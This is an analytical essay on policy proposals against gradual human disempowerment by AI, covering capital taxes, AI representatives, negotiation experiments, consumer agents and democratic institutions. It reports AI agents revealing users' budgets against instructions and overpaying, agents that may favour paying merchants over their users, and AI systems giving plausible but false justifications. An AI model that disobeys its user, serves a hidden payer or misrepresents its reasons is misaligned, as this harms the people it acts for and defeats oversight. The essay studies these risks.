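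Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found that they did not generally become more authoritarian as they came to depend on oil or minerals. If Haber and Menaldo are right, many oil states were already autocracies, and oil revenue mostly funded the existing regimes. That would be encouraging for democracies that are about to receive AI revenue.

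Norway is a counter-example. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), Douglas lists "Norway as a non-rentier state" among the cases he would like someone to study.

Two features of Norway seem especially important. It had universal suffrage by 1913, more than half a century before it found oil, so voters already controlled the government that received the money. The state also still depends on its workers. It puts its oil income into an investment fund and, under a 2001 rule, aims to spend only the fund's expected return, now put at 3% a year. This pays for roughly a quarter of government spending. Most of the rest comes from taxes on the wages, purchases and businesses of people who mostly have jobs.

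Rich democracies share the first advantage, but AI could remove the second. Suppose a country copied Norway and let AI revenue cover at most a quarter of public spending. If other taxes raised £75 billion, it could spend £100 billion. If wages then collapsed and other taxes raised only £30 billion, the rule would limit spending to £40 billion, however rich the AI companies had become. Parliament would almost certainly abandon the rule. Norway's example therefore shows that a democracy can handle an enormous windfall while its people still work, but not what happens when they don't.

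### Would people still own the machines?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, thinks the economic argument fails much earlier. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that they will still own capital, which aligned AI systems can invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition between easily copied workers may leave them with barely enough to pay for their own computing. If they earn more than that, people can tax the income at over 50% and share the revenue.

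Davidson concedes that this would leave economic power highly concentrated, since only a small fraction of people own much capital. He claims that some people will stay in charge, which is compatible with most people losing their influence.

His tax could raise everyone else's incomes, but it would also make them dependent on the government. Suppose 90% of national income comes from capital and 10% from wages, and a tenth of the population owns 90% of the capital. If wages are spread evenly, the other nine-tenths receive 18% of national income, half from wages and half from capital. A 50% tax on capital income, with the proceeds divided equally, would triple their share to 54%, but three-quarters of that would be a government payment that a single budget vote could take away.

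Taxing AI income at 50% would also be hard. Ramzanali cites estimated effective federal tax rates of 1.4% for Amazon, 2.4% for Microsoft and 3.6% for Meta, compared with an official rate of 21%. Norway collects far more from oil, but oil fields can't move to tax havens. A critic commenting on Davidson's post argued that AI systems would be about as hard to tax as corporations, because they could blur the line between spending on themselves and investing in a business.

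Davidson suggests that the government could reduce the dependence by using AI taxes to give everyone a one-time sum, which they would be legally required to invest so they could live on the returns. The government then wouldn't have to decide on a payment every year. Yearly payments can be cut. In 2016, Alaska's governor cut the yearly dividend that the state pays residents from its oil fund by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

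Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights also depend on a state to enforce them, so an endowment would still make people more reliant on the state. Davidson asked why they would rely on it more than they do now. A reply on Kulveit's behalf was that someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This seems right, and it applies to any remedy that leaves people with income but no work.

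Owners can also keep formal title to something after losing control of it. Kulveit's example was British customs revenue, which the king once controlled and could spend. Officials still collect it in the king's name, but he has almost no say over it. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through rebellion and an execution, not through gentle change. The example still supports the point about ownership, but it doesn't show that owners would lose control peacefully.

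Davidson's argument is strongest if AI systems faithfully serve their owners and ownership is widespread. An endowment would help spread ownership, but it would be far safer to hand it out while people still have the votes and bargaining power to protect it.

### AI that still needs people

All of these schemes give people money, but they don't give anyone a reason to need people. AI that worked best in partnership with people would preserve that reason. The 2025 paper did not propose this, but Douglas later did. He thinks developers are building agents to replace people partly because replacement is the easiest target. He wants benchmarks that score a person and an AI working together, so that developers compete to improve the team. He also wants better tools for working with AI in fields other than programming. Tests with people are expensive, however, and he thinks it is harder to train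 a model to ask good questions than to make its user think the job is done.

Most benchmarks give higher scores to AI that can replace workers. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that compares AI with human experts on realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched the experts, and newer models have since outscored it, yet the economic effects remained muted. One possible reason is that people still contribute something the benchmark doesn't measure.

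A team benchmark would have to measure the person's contribution. Suppose an AI completes 70 of 100 tasks alone and 80 with a person's help. A year later, a better model completes 90 alone and 91 with help. The team's score has risen by 11, but the person's contribution has fallen from 10 tasks to 1. A developer could top a team benchmark by building a better replacement for the person. The benchmark should report both the AI's solo score and the team's score, and sponsors should reward a larger gap between them only if the AI's solo score hasn't fallen.

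Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. The experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier, which has improved a lot since, so there are probably now more tasks where a person and AI together do worse than the AI alone.

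Pairing a worker with AI can also help that worker at another's expense. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave product development problems to 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. The AI made each person more productive, but an employer might reasonably conclude from this result that half as many people were needed.

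Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, commented on Douglas's post that he doubted any of this would gain useful time. He expected full automation to arrive soon anyway, with at most a small delay. He also thought the best way to make AI more helpful to people would usually be to make it more capable in general, which would bring replacement closer. Douglas agreed that full automation would probably come eventually, but thought it valuable to extend the period when people and AI together outperform AI alone, because he saw it as a crucial window for useful work. He added that better ways of working with AI might draw investment away from replacements, but admitted that this could backfire.

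Another commenter gave a reason to think the window will close quickly. If AI can do 90% of a job, the employer may still have to keep the person, so most of the savings come from automating the last 10%. Greenblatt therefore seems right that better teamwork tools won't delay automation much across the economy. Douglas's case is stronger for particular jobs, especially where employers have reasons besides cost to keep people.

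Taxes could discourage AI that complements workers. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* objects that a tax on computing treats every use of AI as replacing labour, when some uses complement it. A government could support complementary uses more directly through what it buys. For example, a public health service could buy diagnostic software only if trials showed that doctors using it made fewer mistakes than the software alone.

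| Item | As written, January 2025 | December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive taxes on AI revenue, to redistribute income | Partly specified | Partly specified; actionable only as a way to raise money | A way to keep people from depending on the state that pays them, and a test of influence as well as income |
| Subsidies for human participation in key sectors | Partly specified | Partly specified | Sectors chosen for the influence their workers have, and a test |
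| A one-time endowment that people must invest | Not proposed | Partly specified | A legislature willing to fund it, protection against later repeal, and a test |
| AI that complements workers | Not proposed | Partly specified | Funders or buyers that require results for people and AI together and for AI alone |

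## Would an AI representative for every person preserve their influence?

A government could try to give each person a capable AI system to represent them, instead of trying to keep people useful alongside AI. Kulveit and colleagues recommended such AI representatives only briefly. *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) goes further and links them to a legal duty on AI companies. The "intelligence curse" is the related worry that governments and companies will neglect people whose labour they no longer need. Greenblatt wrote the post in about an hour and a half and is sceptical of parts of the threat, so he left many details open.

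### A representative, and the right to retrain it

The AI representative Greenblatt proposes would advise one person and act on that person's instructions. It might invest their savings, or warn them that a company's managers no longer answer to its shareholders or that voters are losing control of their government. It would tell them when they seemed to be making a mistake by their own standards. People already have votes, savings and legal rights, and Greenblatt thinks most of the problem would go away if they had help using them well.

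Preserving people's influence this way depends on each person's representative being about as good as anyone else's. For example, if a saver with £10,000 can invest as well as a fund with £1 billion, both sums grow at the same rate and the saver's share of wealth doesn't shrink.

The company that trains an AI representative decides whom it is loyal to. Greenblatt therefore proposes mandatory interoperability, a law or industry norm that would require AI companies to let other firms change how their models behave. Those firms could fine-tune a model (train it further on examples they choose) and would get any other access they needed to align it differently. Outside inspectors would check that the company hadn't tampered with this access. In a more robust version, AI companies would give their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, to several secure third parties, which would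 provide this access themselves.

Many firms could then sell versions of the same powerful model and compete on how faithfully each one served its user. Someone who suspected her representative of favouring advertisers could switch to another that was just as capable. Greenblatt wants to spread power as openly published models do, but without their dangers. Nobody can recall a published model, but a shared filter on these services could still block help with bioweapons. AI companies would keep selling access and might earn about as much as before. But they could no longer use their terms of service to decide who may build a representative, or would at least have to be open about how they ban people.

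| | Mandatory interoperability | AI representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Who would require it | A legislature, or companies following a norm | Not specified; Greenblatt hopes for pressure on AI companies |
| Who would supply it | AI companies provide the models, and other firms retrain them | Firms competing to serve users faithfully |
| Who would inspect it | Third parties, which might also hold the weights | Not specified |
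| Who would pay | Firms buying access, and presumably their customers | Not specified |

Greenblatt cites telecoms as a precedent, and that case suggests an interoperability law would need a price rule. When European regulators made former telephone monopolies rent their lines to rivals in the early 2000s, they also had to control the rent, because a monopoly could otherwise have obeyed the rule while charging more than any rival could pay.

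One commenter on the post couldn't see how fine-tuning would help, since models are already trained to be helpful and most people have no special data to add. The commenter attributed AI companies' power to their profits and to having better models than the public. Another commenter replied that competition among the retraining firms might reduce those profits, and that people could safely use models too dangerous to publish. Neither effect closes the gap between a company's internal models and the ones it sells. To address that gap, Greenblatt proposes that companies release models more often.

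### Companies and states would have representatives too

Kulveit (2025) replied within days in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He supposes, for illustration, that people hold 60% of the agency in the world, corporations 20% and states 20%. If each person gets an AI representative, corporations and states will presumably get them too, and theirs will be stronger because they can spend more on computing.

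Kulveit didn't say how much stronger. Suppose AI doubles people's effective agency and multiplies that of corporations and states by ten. People go from 60 to 120, and corporations and states go from 20 to 200 each, for a total of 520. This is relative disempowerment, because people's share drops from 60% to about 23% even though each person can do twice as much as before.

People's share depends mostly on how much AI helps corporations and states relative to people. If it helps corporations and states *k* times as much, people's share is 60 ÷ (60 + 40*k*).

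| How much more AI helps corporations and states (*k*) | People's share |
|---|---|
| The same | 60% |
| 1.5 times | 50% |
| 5 times | 23% |
| 10 times | 13% |

The starting split matters too. If people began with 80%, the same multipliers would leave them with 44%.

I expect Greenblatt would attack the assumption that corporations and states are separate from people. Shareholders own companies and voters elect governments, and the AI representatives he proposes are meant to help both groups keep control. If they enabled people to direct half of what corporations and states do, people would influence about 62% of the total ((120 + 200) ÷ 520). So the two men disagree less about arithmetic than about whether good advice can keep large organisations answerable to the people they formally belong to.

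Kulveit has two reasons to expect a large *k*. First, companies now rely on human brains, just as their customers do. A person who sues a big company faces a better legal team, but it is still a team of people, and the person can sometimes outsmart them. AI would let money buy better thinking directly. Second, companies now spread their thinking across thousands of employees, who lose information and get in each other's way. AI would remove that handicap. Kulveit expects a cheap model working for him to lose to an expensive one working for a corporation.

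His other reason is that a company's AI systems can share information and pursue one goal, while individuals' representatives serve millions of people who want different things. This would be a problem even if every system were equally capable. A commenter on Kulveit's post objected that representatives could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, at least for people with shared values. That seems plausible for simple common interests. For example, the representatives of 50,000 customers could agree within minutes to leave an electricity supplier, which the customers would be unlikely to manage themselves, but it would be much harder for the representatives to agree on a tax system.

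People would also have unequal representatives. Suppose the richest tenth hold half of people's 60% of influence and can afford AI that multiplies their agency by ten, while everyone else's only doubles. The richest tenth would go from 30 to 300 and everyone else from 30 to 60. The 40 not held by people would also grow tenfold, to 400, for a total of 760. People as a whole would keep 47%, but the share of the poorer nine-tenths would fall from 30% to 8%.

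A different commenter agreed with Kulveit and worried about this kind of inequality. They wanted the government to assign every citizen an equally powerful AI, let each citizen choose its values, and have the AIs debate under fixed rules, like a legislature the size of the population. The government would also have to ban stronger private representatives. Kulveit thinks representatives would help marginally, but that people would still need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

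### Too late, captured, or with nothing to bargain with

The most detailed criticism of Greenblatt's proposals came from another commenter on his post, who imagined a person of ordinary ability and little spare time facing the legal teams of corporations and government departments. The commenter argued that while AI is only moderately good, its results depend on the user's skill and money, so the powerful win. Once AI is good enough that the user's skill doesn't matter, it is also good enough to replace the user, who by then has already lost their influence.

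Greenblatt concedes that good advisers might not arrive before much of the disempowerment has happened. But the commenter's two thresholds could be reached at different times. AI could win a plumber's tax appeal years before a robot could fix a boiler, and a representative could help the plumber during those years. The argument is more worrying for office workers, because an AI system that can argue their case can probably also do much of their work.

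The commenter also expected the powerful to capture any body that distributed AI representatives. Someone would have to train the representatives faithfully and pay for their computing, including for people without income. A government could then make the reasonable-sounding demand that every representative be loyal to the law first, and later rewrite the law. A reply pointed out that "the powers that be" are not one group. American politicians and companies compete for influence, and while some would try to corrupt the system, others would have reasons to defend it.

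With Greenblatt's competing suppliers, there would be no single distributor, but someone would still have to pay for the representatives. A government could give people vouchers to use with a supplier of their choice, as some countries do for schools. That would give the government less control over the representatives' loyalties, although it could still abuse its power to approve suppliers.

The last objection concerns people who have nothing to offer. Suppose a warehouse worker needs £12 an hour to live and a robot does the job for £4. No wage would be acceptable to both the worker and the warehouse, so negotiating skill makes no difference. The commenter wondered what a representative could advise then, short of organising people to seize the data centres. Greenblatt never answered, because he had decided not to spend time on the comments, but his post implies a reply. He wants people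 to negotiate while they still have power, so their representatives would have to use today's votes and wages to secure something that lasts, such as the one-time endowment Davidson suggested. Once the wages are gone, a representative would have little left to protect except the vote.

### What happens when unequal agents negotiate?

Kulveit argued that anyone who puts their hopes in AI representatives should be extremely curious about how AI systems of different strengths bargain. His research group had begun experiments on this but cut them to almost nothing for lack of funding. Other researchers have since run several such experiments.

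In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025), nine language models negotiated with one another over the prices of real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its user's budget, and only the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost. Compared with negotiations between two copies of the strong model DeepSeek-R1, replacing the buyer with a weaker model raised the average price by 1% to 2%, while replacing the seller with one lowered it by 7% to 14%.

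A weaker AI agent could hurt people both when they sell and when they buy. People sell far less often than they buy, but what most people sell is their labour, and their income depends on its price. When they buy, even a small rise in price can take a large part of their gain from the deal. Suppose a dealer would accept $9,000 for a car, a buyer would pay up to $10,000, and they settle at $9,500, so each gains $500. If the buyer has a weaker agent that pays 2% more, the buyer loses $190, or 38% of that gain.

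*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulated supply-chain bargaining and measured profits instead of prices, did find large gaps between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 earned $824 as a buyer against the smaller GPT-5-mini. When the models swapped roles, GPT-5-mini earned $562, about a third less.

Weak agents also made mistakes that a careful person wouldn't. The smallest of Zhu and colleagues' nine models, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases. Several models revealed the budget to the seller despite instructions not to, and some then paid more than the retail price. Most models also bargained less hard when the budget was bigger, so a user who gave an agent full access to a bank account might pay more.

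These were simulations, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real belongings. For a week in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each had $100 to spend and let Claude agents buy and sell for them. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted, and then the agents negotiated without consulting anyone. In the version of the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

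The experiment also included three other versions of the same market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku, and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, so tougher instructions did not appear to make up for a weaker model.

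The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred Haiku, a split that chance would often produce. The sample was small, and all of the participants worked for the company that makes both models. Still, the result suggests that user satisfaction surveys would be a poor test of AI representatives, and that someone would have to compare the prices they get.

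The objection about bargaining resources has been tested less. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied how good each side's alternative was if talks failed, which normally determines who has more bargaining power. This mostly did not affect how the models bargained. In three of four sets of results, the median price was identical whether the seller's alternative was strong or weak. For now, that may protect people with poor alternatives and keep people with good ones from benefiting from them. Better models will probably learn to exploit a stronger bargaining position, and then a person with no alternative job would do worse against them.

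All of these experiments concern prices, and none of them let one side's agents work as a team, which is the advantage Kulveit expects companies to have. A more relevant trial could take 2,000 people who had been refused a disability benefit, offer strong AI representatives to 1,000 of them chosen at random, and count how many in each half got the decision changed. Even that would probably overestimate how much representatives would help if everyone had one. The office could read 1,000 well-argued appeals, but it would soon use its own AI to answer them if everyone had a representative.

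### Whom do Muse and Dots work for?

Millions of people already have something like a representative. In September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can browse the web, send emails and negotiate for its user. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). On 2 December, OpenAI opened its equivalent, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) covers the rivalry.

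AI agents such as Muse and dots can be useful to people with little time or expertise. *Your agent, whose interests?* (Azhar, 2026) mentions a Muse user who got $250 of credit for a delayed flight within five minutes of asking. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price drop on a television its user bought and prepares a refund request for the user to approve.

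But Meta and OpenAI earn their money differently. Muse is free for most purposes, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. Azhar, who writes about technology and is enthusiastic about agents, thinks a butler's loyalty "can't be in two places" and will go to whoever pays. Expedia has signed up to work with Muse, so a user asking for a hotel can't easily tell whether Expedia's offer was the best one. Amazon has blocked Muse, which also affects the choice of sellers. OpenAI charges Dots users a subscription, so it has less reason to favour a seller, though it could charge merchants too.

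According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the company's agent asks the user before it buys anything or sends an email, keeps a record of its actions, and doesn't share conversations with Meta's advertising systems. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that purchases through OpenAI's Wallet feature also need the user's approval. Requiring approval stops purchases that people don't want, but it does much less about options they never see, and users who have to approve many purchases a week may start approving them without checking.

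These agents fall well short of what Greenblatt had in mind. They save people money, but neither company advertises an agent that would warn its owners if they were losing political influence. Meta's customers also can't take Muse's underlying model to another firm and have it retrained. People who pay Meta more get more advanced models, which is the inequality that Anthropic's participants failed to notice.

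### A duty of loyalty

An American who hires a lawyer or an estate agent can generally expect loyalty, because agency law requires it of people who act for others. Software can't owe a legal duty, so any duty would have to fall on the company that provides it, which also writes the terms of service. *Loyal Agent Evals*, a framework for testing AI agents against legal standards, treats this as a central problem. Its baseline is fiduciary duty, the obligation to put a client's interests ahead of one's own, and it warns that terms of service can move the risk back to users.

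The framework also identifies a minimum protection that contracts can't remove. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, people can undo some mistaken automated transactions if the software gave them no chance to correct the error. That rule covers mistakes, so it wouldn't help someone whose agent deliberately steered her towards a more expensive hotel. Consumer protection agencies could act if Meta broke a published promise, but they couldn't use that ground against a company that never promised to ignore its fees.

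Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal register of trusted AI agents and a requirement that agents behave like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The proposal doesn't appear to have become law. A narrower rule would ban merchant fees for AI agents. It has a precedent in Britain, which since the end of 2012 has barred financial advisers from taking commission on the investments they recommend to ordinary savers. Advisers now charge their clients instead, and many people with small savings go without advice. Banning merchant fees would probably have a similar drawback. It would remove Muse's conflict of interest but also much of Meta's reason to offer it free, so the poorest users might lose their representative unless someone else paid.

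Regulators could test agents' loyalty before choosing a rule. *Loyal Agent Evals* includes 40 scenarios for consumer agents. A regulator could also send an agent 400 requests for a hotel room, each with a cheaper and a more expensive offer for the same room. It would run the requests twice, once with the more expensive seller paying the agent's maker a fee and once without. If the agent chose the more expensive offer 60 times with the fee and 20 times without it, the fee would have changed about one choice in ten. The agent's maker would have to switch the fees on and off for the test, which a law could require.

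| Item | As written, January 2025 | December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI representatives | Partly specified | Partly specified | Someone to pay for people who can't, a limit on unequal strength, and a test of influence as well as prices |
| Mandatory interoperability | Not proposed | Partly specified | A legislature willing to require it, a rule on the price of access, and a test |
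| A duty of loyalty for consumer agents | Not proposed | Actionable as consumer protection; partly specified as a way to preserve influence | A law in force, and agents that protect more than their owners' spending |

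## Can institutions be made to serve people whose labour they no longer need?

Even a loyal AI representative has to deal with courts, ministries and parliaments that may no longer need the person it represents. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also wanted to strengthen those institutions, through faster and more representative democracy, AI outputs that people can understand, institutions that stay robust when human labour is obsolete, and tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. The cultural norms they wanted are also relevant, because voters rarely defend an institution they don't care about.

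Each of these ideas has some real-world counterpart. Most of these counterparts give people better information or a better chance to be heard, and only a few require anyone to do what the people decide.

### Common ground in fifteen minutes

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is an AI mediator for small groups. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 statements that the group might accept. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system counts the predicted rankings as votes to pick the leading statements. The members then rank those statements themselves, criticise the winner and get a revised version. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

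The 5,734 participants in the original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators, and their views often converged afterwards. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion. The revised statements gave minorities too much weight, which nobody had voted for, though some groups might welcome it.

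The groups also had no power over the questions they discussed. Tessler and colleagues describe a public consultation that did change a rule. In the early 2000s, Americans began to complain that the system for allocating donated kidneys was unfair. It took 20 years and many rounds of comments from patients, doctors and advocates to produce a new formula, which weighed ten factors. An AI mediator could have drafted compromises faster, but probably wouldn't have saved most of that time, because people arguing over who gets a kidney disagree about more than wording.

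Mass participation also takes time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. At 15 minutes a question, a citizen who took part in 300 parliamentary decisions a year would spend 75 hours on them. Letting an AI representative take part instead would save citizens that time, but the quality of their participation would then depend on the representative.

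In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 participants allocate real money in groups of three. In each round, a group had five minutes to discuss by text chat how to divide a budget among three charities, usually with an AI facilitator. The researchers split $7,200 among nine charities according to the participants' final choices, giving more weight to groups that agreed more.

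The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they felt it included everyone, although transcripts showed that participation was no more equal. They also trusted the process more in the conditions where facilitators steered the outcome. If a city let residents divide £100 million this way, a 5.5-point shift would move £5.5 million, and residents would probably still approve of the process.

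A city could test whether facilitators steer such votes before making them binding. It could randomly assign 300 groups to one of several facilitators or to none, give them all the same question, and compare the results.

### Who has to listen?

Ireland gave deliberation legal force by following an advisory citizens' assembly with a binding referendum. In 2017, the assembly's 99 citizens, chosen to resemble the population, recommended replacing the constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament then called a referendum, and in 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove the ban.

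Governments often ignore citizens' advice when they keep the final decision. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. *Lost in Translation* (2025) argues that policymakers aren't really listening to what citizens tell them about AI either. It suggests governments could use AI to make sense of large numbers of comments. That would help officials who want to know what people think, but it wouldn't give other officials a reason to care.

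### Explanations that people can use

People struggle to challenge decisions they don't understand. European courts have already enforced part of what Kulveit and colleagues wanted. In Austria, a customer was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. In 2025, the EU's highest court held that the firm responsible for the check had to explain, in a form the customer could follow, which personal data it had used and how. Providing a complex formula wouldn't be enough. In 2020, a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system for detecting likely welfare fraud, partly because outsiders couldn't check how it worked.

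An AI system asked to justify a refusal may give a clear, plausible reason that had nothing to do with the result. A regulator could test for this by giving 300 rejected applicants their explanations, along with three altered versions of their applications, only one of which would succeed. Each applicant would then try to pick the successful version. Guessing would produce about 100 correct answers. If 240 applicants chose correctly, the explanations would contain real information about how the system decides. If only 105 did, the explanations would be close to worthless.

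The duty to explain also applies only to individual decisions. The hypothetical bank that never invited 80,000 people to apply for loans made no decision about them that they could ask it to explain. Someone would have to explain the combined effect of a system like that to the public or to parliament, and no general law seems to require this.

### Forecasts and bargaining

Of all the tools Kulveit and colleagues asked for, forecasting has improved the most. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, chosen from 173, on 99 questions in spring 2026. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, compared with 20.03 points a year earlier. By summer the gap was 0.26 points, small enough to be chance, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models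 have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion using a different benchmark. (Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.)

The tournaments don't show whether AI can foresee a loss of influence over decades. A typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in one quarter, and the spring questions all had answers within a few months.

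It also matters who can act on a good forecast. A trader can profit from one the same day, while a voter has to persuade millions of other people. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lets anyone compare AI forecasts with those of experts and the Metaculus community, but no official has to respond to the forecasts.

Disaster relief shows how to make a forecast binding. In July 2020, a forecast of severe floods in Bangladesh triggered a plan that aid agencies had agreed in advance, and a United Nations fund released about $5 million before the floods peaked. A parliament could similarly commit to holding a vote within 60 days whenever a panel of forecasters gave at least a 50% chance that a ministry would be unable to run its benefits system without AI by 2030. Elected politicians would still make the decision, but the forecast would force them to make it.

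Collective bargaining has already produced binding limits on AI. American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Their new contract barred studios from requiring writers to use AI and from treating AI-generated text as source material that could reduce a writer's credit. The writers won because the studios needed them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine suggest in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI tools could help many parties negotiate contracts that used to take too much time. But better coordination wouldn't give workers the leverage of a strike if their employer didn't need them.

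### Faster courts, slower delegation

In their essays, Drago and Laine propose a broader programme for democratic institutions that includes campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws and a more competent civil service. They also want faster courts and legislatures, because a government that uses AI could otherwise act before anyone had time to stop it. Finally, they propose AI tools that would track which companies lobbied for a bill, audit governments without revealing private information, and tell politicians in detail what their voters think.

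One suggestion is that people could trust AI as a neutral adviser because a language model has something close to a "point-of-view from nowhere". The charity experiment is a reason to doubt this, because the facilitators measurably affected where the money went even though their instructions were about how to run a discussion.

Subramanyam Sahoo argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that institutions will come to see human deliberation as an expensive delay and cut it, until nobody is left who knows how to challenge an AI system's recommendation. He wants some decisions to be slower, and would reserve some high-impact ones for people, even where AI would decide better, so that they keep the ability to govern. He would also give long-term work, such as disaster prevention, a constitutionally protected budget that only a supermajority could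 change. He proposes separate forums for different regions and generations to keep debating what society should value. He also proposes capital controls and limits on companies' political speech to make it harder to turn economic power into political power.

The two programmes are compatible if they speed up and delay different decisions. A court might need to suspend a cut that an AI made to disability payments within two days, while parliament could take a year to decide whether AI should run disability payments at all.

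Sahoo supports his proposals with a simulation. Without intervention, human capacity to contest AI decisions falls past the point of no return after about 18 years. Formal rights to contest decisions delay this to about 25 years, and protected budgets to about 38. The model, however, largely assumes this result. Each year it multiplies capacity by

1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09 (if people don't use their capacity),

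where *D* is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. If AI makes every decision and people never practise, they lose 17% of their capacity a year and have about 3% left after 18 years. Nothing in the equation lets capacity grow, for example through hiring or training. The simulation can therefore show how quickly capacity declines under these assumptions, but not that the decline is inevitable.

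He also compares the model with American budgets, reporting that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. He calls this a drop from 86% to 52% of federal spending, but $150 billion was only about a twentieth of federal spending in 2007, so the percentages must refer to something narrower. The decline would support his claim that crises crowd out prevention, but it provides little evidence about AI, which played almost no part in those budgets.

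In 2010, the US Congress passed an ordinary law funding the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve, to protect its budget from yearly political fights. In 2025, the bureau's acting director declined to request its next payment, and Congress cut the maximum the bureau could receive by nearly half. Constitutional protection would be harder to undo, but also much harder to enact.

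Sahoo warns that formal complaint procedures could make matters worse. People who see that they can object may accept more delegation, without noticing that objections almost never succeed. He calls this "legitimacy laundering". An agency could guard against it by publishing how many objections succeed, and by planting errors to test whether valid objections succeed.

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo proposes the strongest form of public power in any of these programmes. Permanent citizens' assemblies, chosen by lottery with guaranteed places for cultural minorities, would issue binding mandates to regulators. A company couldn't launch a new class of cultural AI, such as a companion chatbot, until an assembly had reviewed it. An international body would help countries recognise each other's standards.

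An index would track four things:

- how much of people's attention goes to work made by people
- how much human oversight there is of what platforms recommend
- how much social time people spend with each other, as opposed to AI
- how diverse AI-made culture is compared with human culture

The index could miss the problem it is meant to detect. Suppose AI-made culture scores 3 for diversity and human culture scores 4, giving a ratio of 0.75. If AI then made human culture more uniform, lowering its score to 3, the ratio would rise to a perfect 1. Sahoo recognises this and wants the assemblies to adjust the standard.

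Regulators could also miss a slow decline, because they would only have to investigate when a measure fell by more than a set number of points within 12 months. If that number were 5, a measure could fall by 4 points a year, from 80 to 40 in a decade, without prompting an investigation. A fixed minimum for every measure would solve this, and the paper does mention warning levels.

| Proposal | Who would decide | How it would preserve influence | Test |
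|---|---|---|---|
| Faster courts and legislatures | Legislatures | They could stop a government in time | None given; the time taken to suspend an unlawful decision would work |
| Campaign finance and anti-corruption reform | Legislatures | Money would buy less policy | None given |
| Protected prevention budgets | Whoever can amend the constitution | Experts who can challenge AI would stay in their jobs | How long those experts stay |
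| Decisions reserved for people | Not specified | People would keep practising | How often people challenge AI recommendations, which also falls if the AI improves |
| Limits on companies' political speech | Legislatures; in the United States, probably only a constitutional amendment | Economic power would buy less political power | None given |
| Citizens' assemblies with binding mandates | Legislatures, which would have to create them | Regulators would have to follow the mandates | The cultural index, with the weaknesses above |

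All of these are partly specified. No government appears to have adopted the assemblies or the protected budgets in the form Sahoo proposes.

### What if AI has shaped what voters want?

More direct democracy would give people's preferences more influence, but people get many of their preferences from their culture. Sahoo argues that elections, boycotts and public consultations all depend on people noticing that something is wrong. If AI gradually changes what they value, they may never feel a loss.

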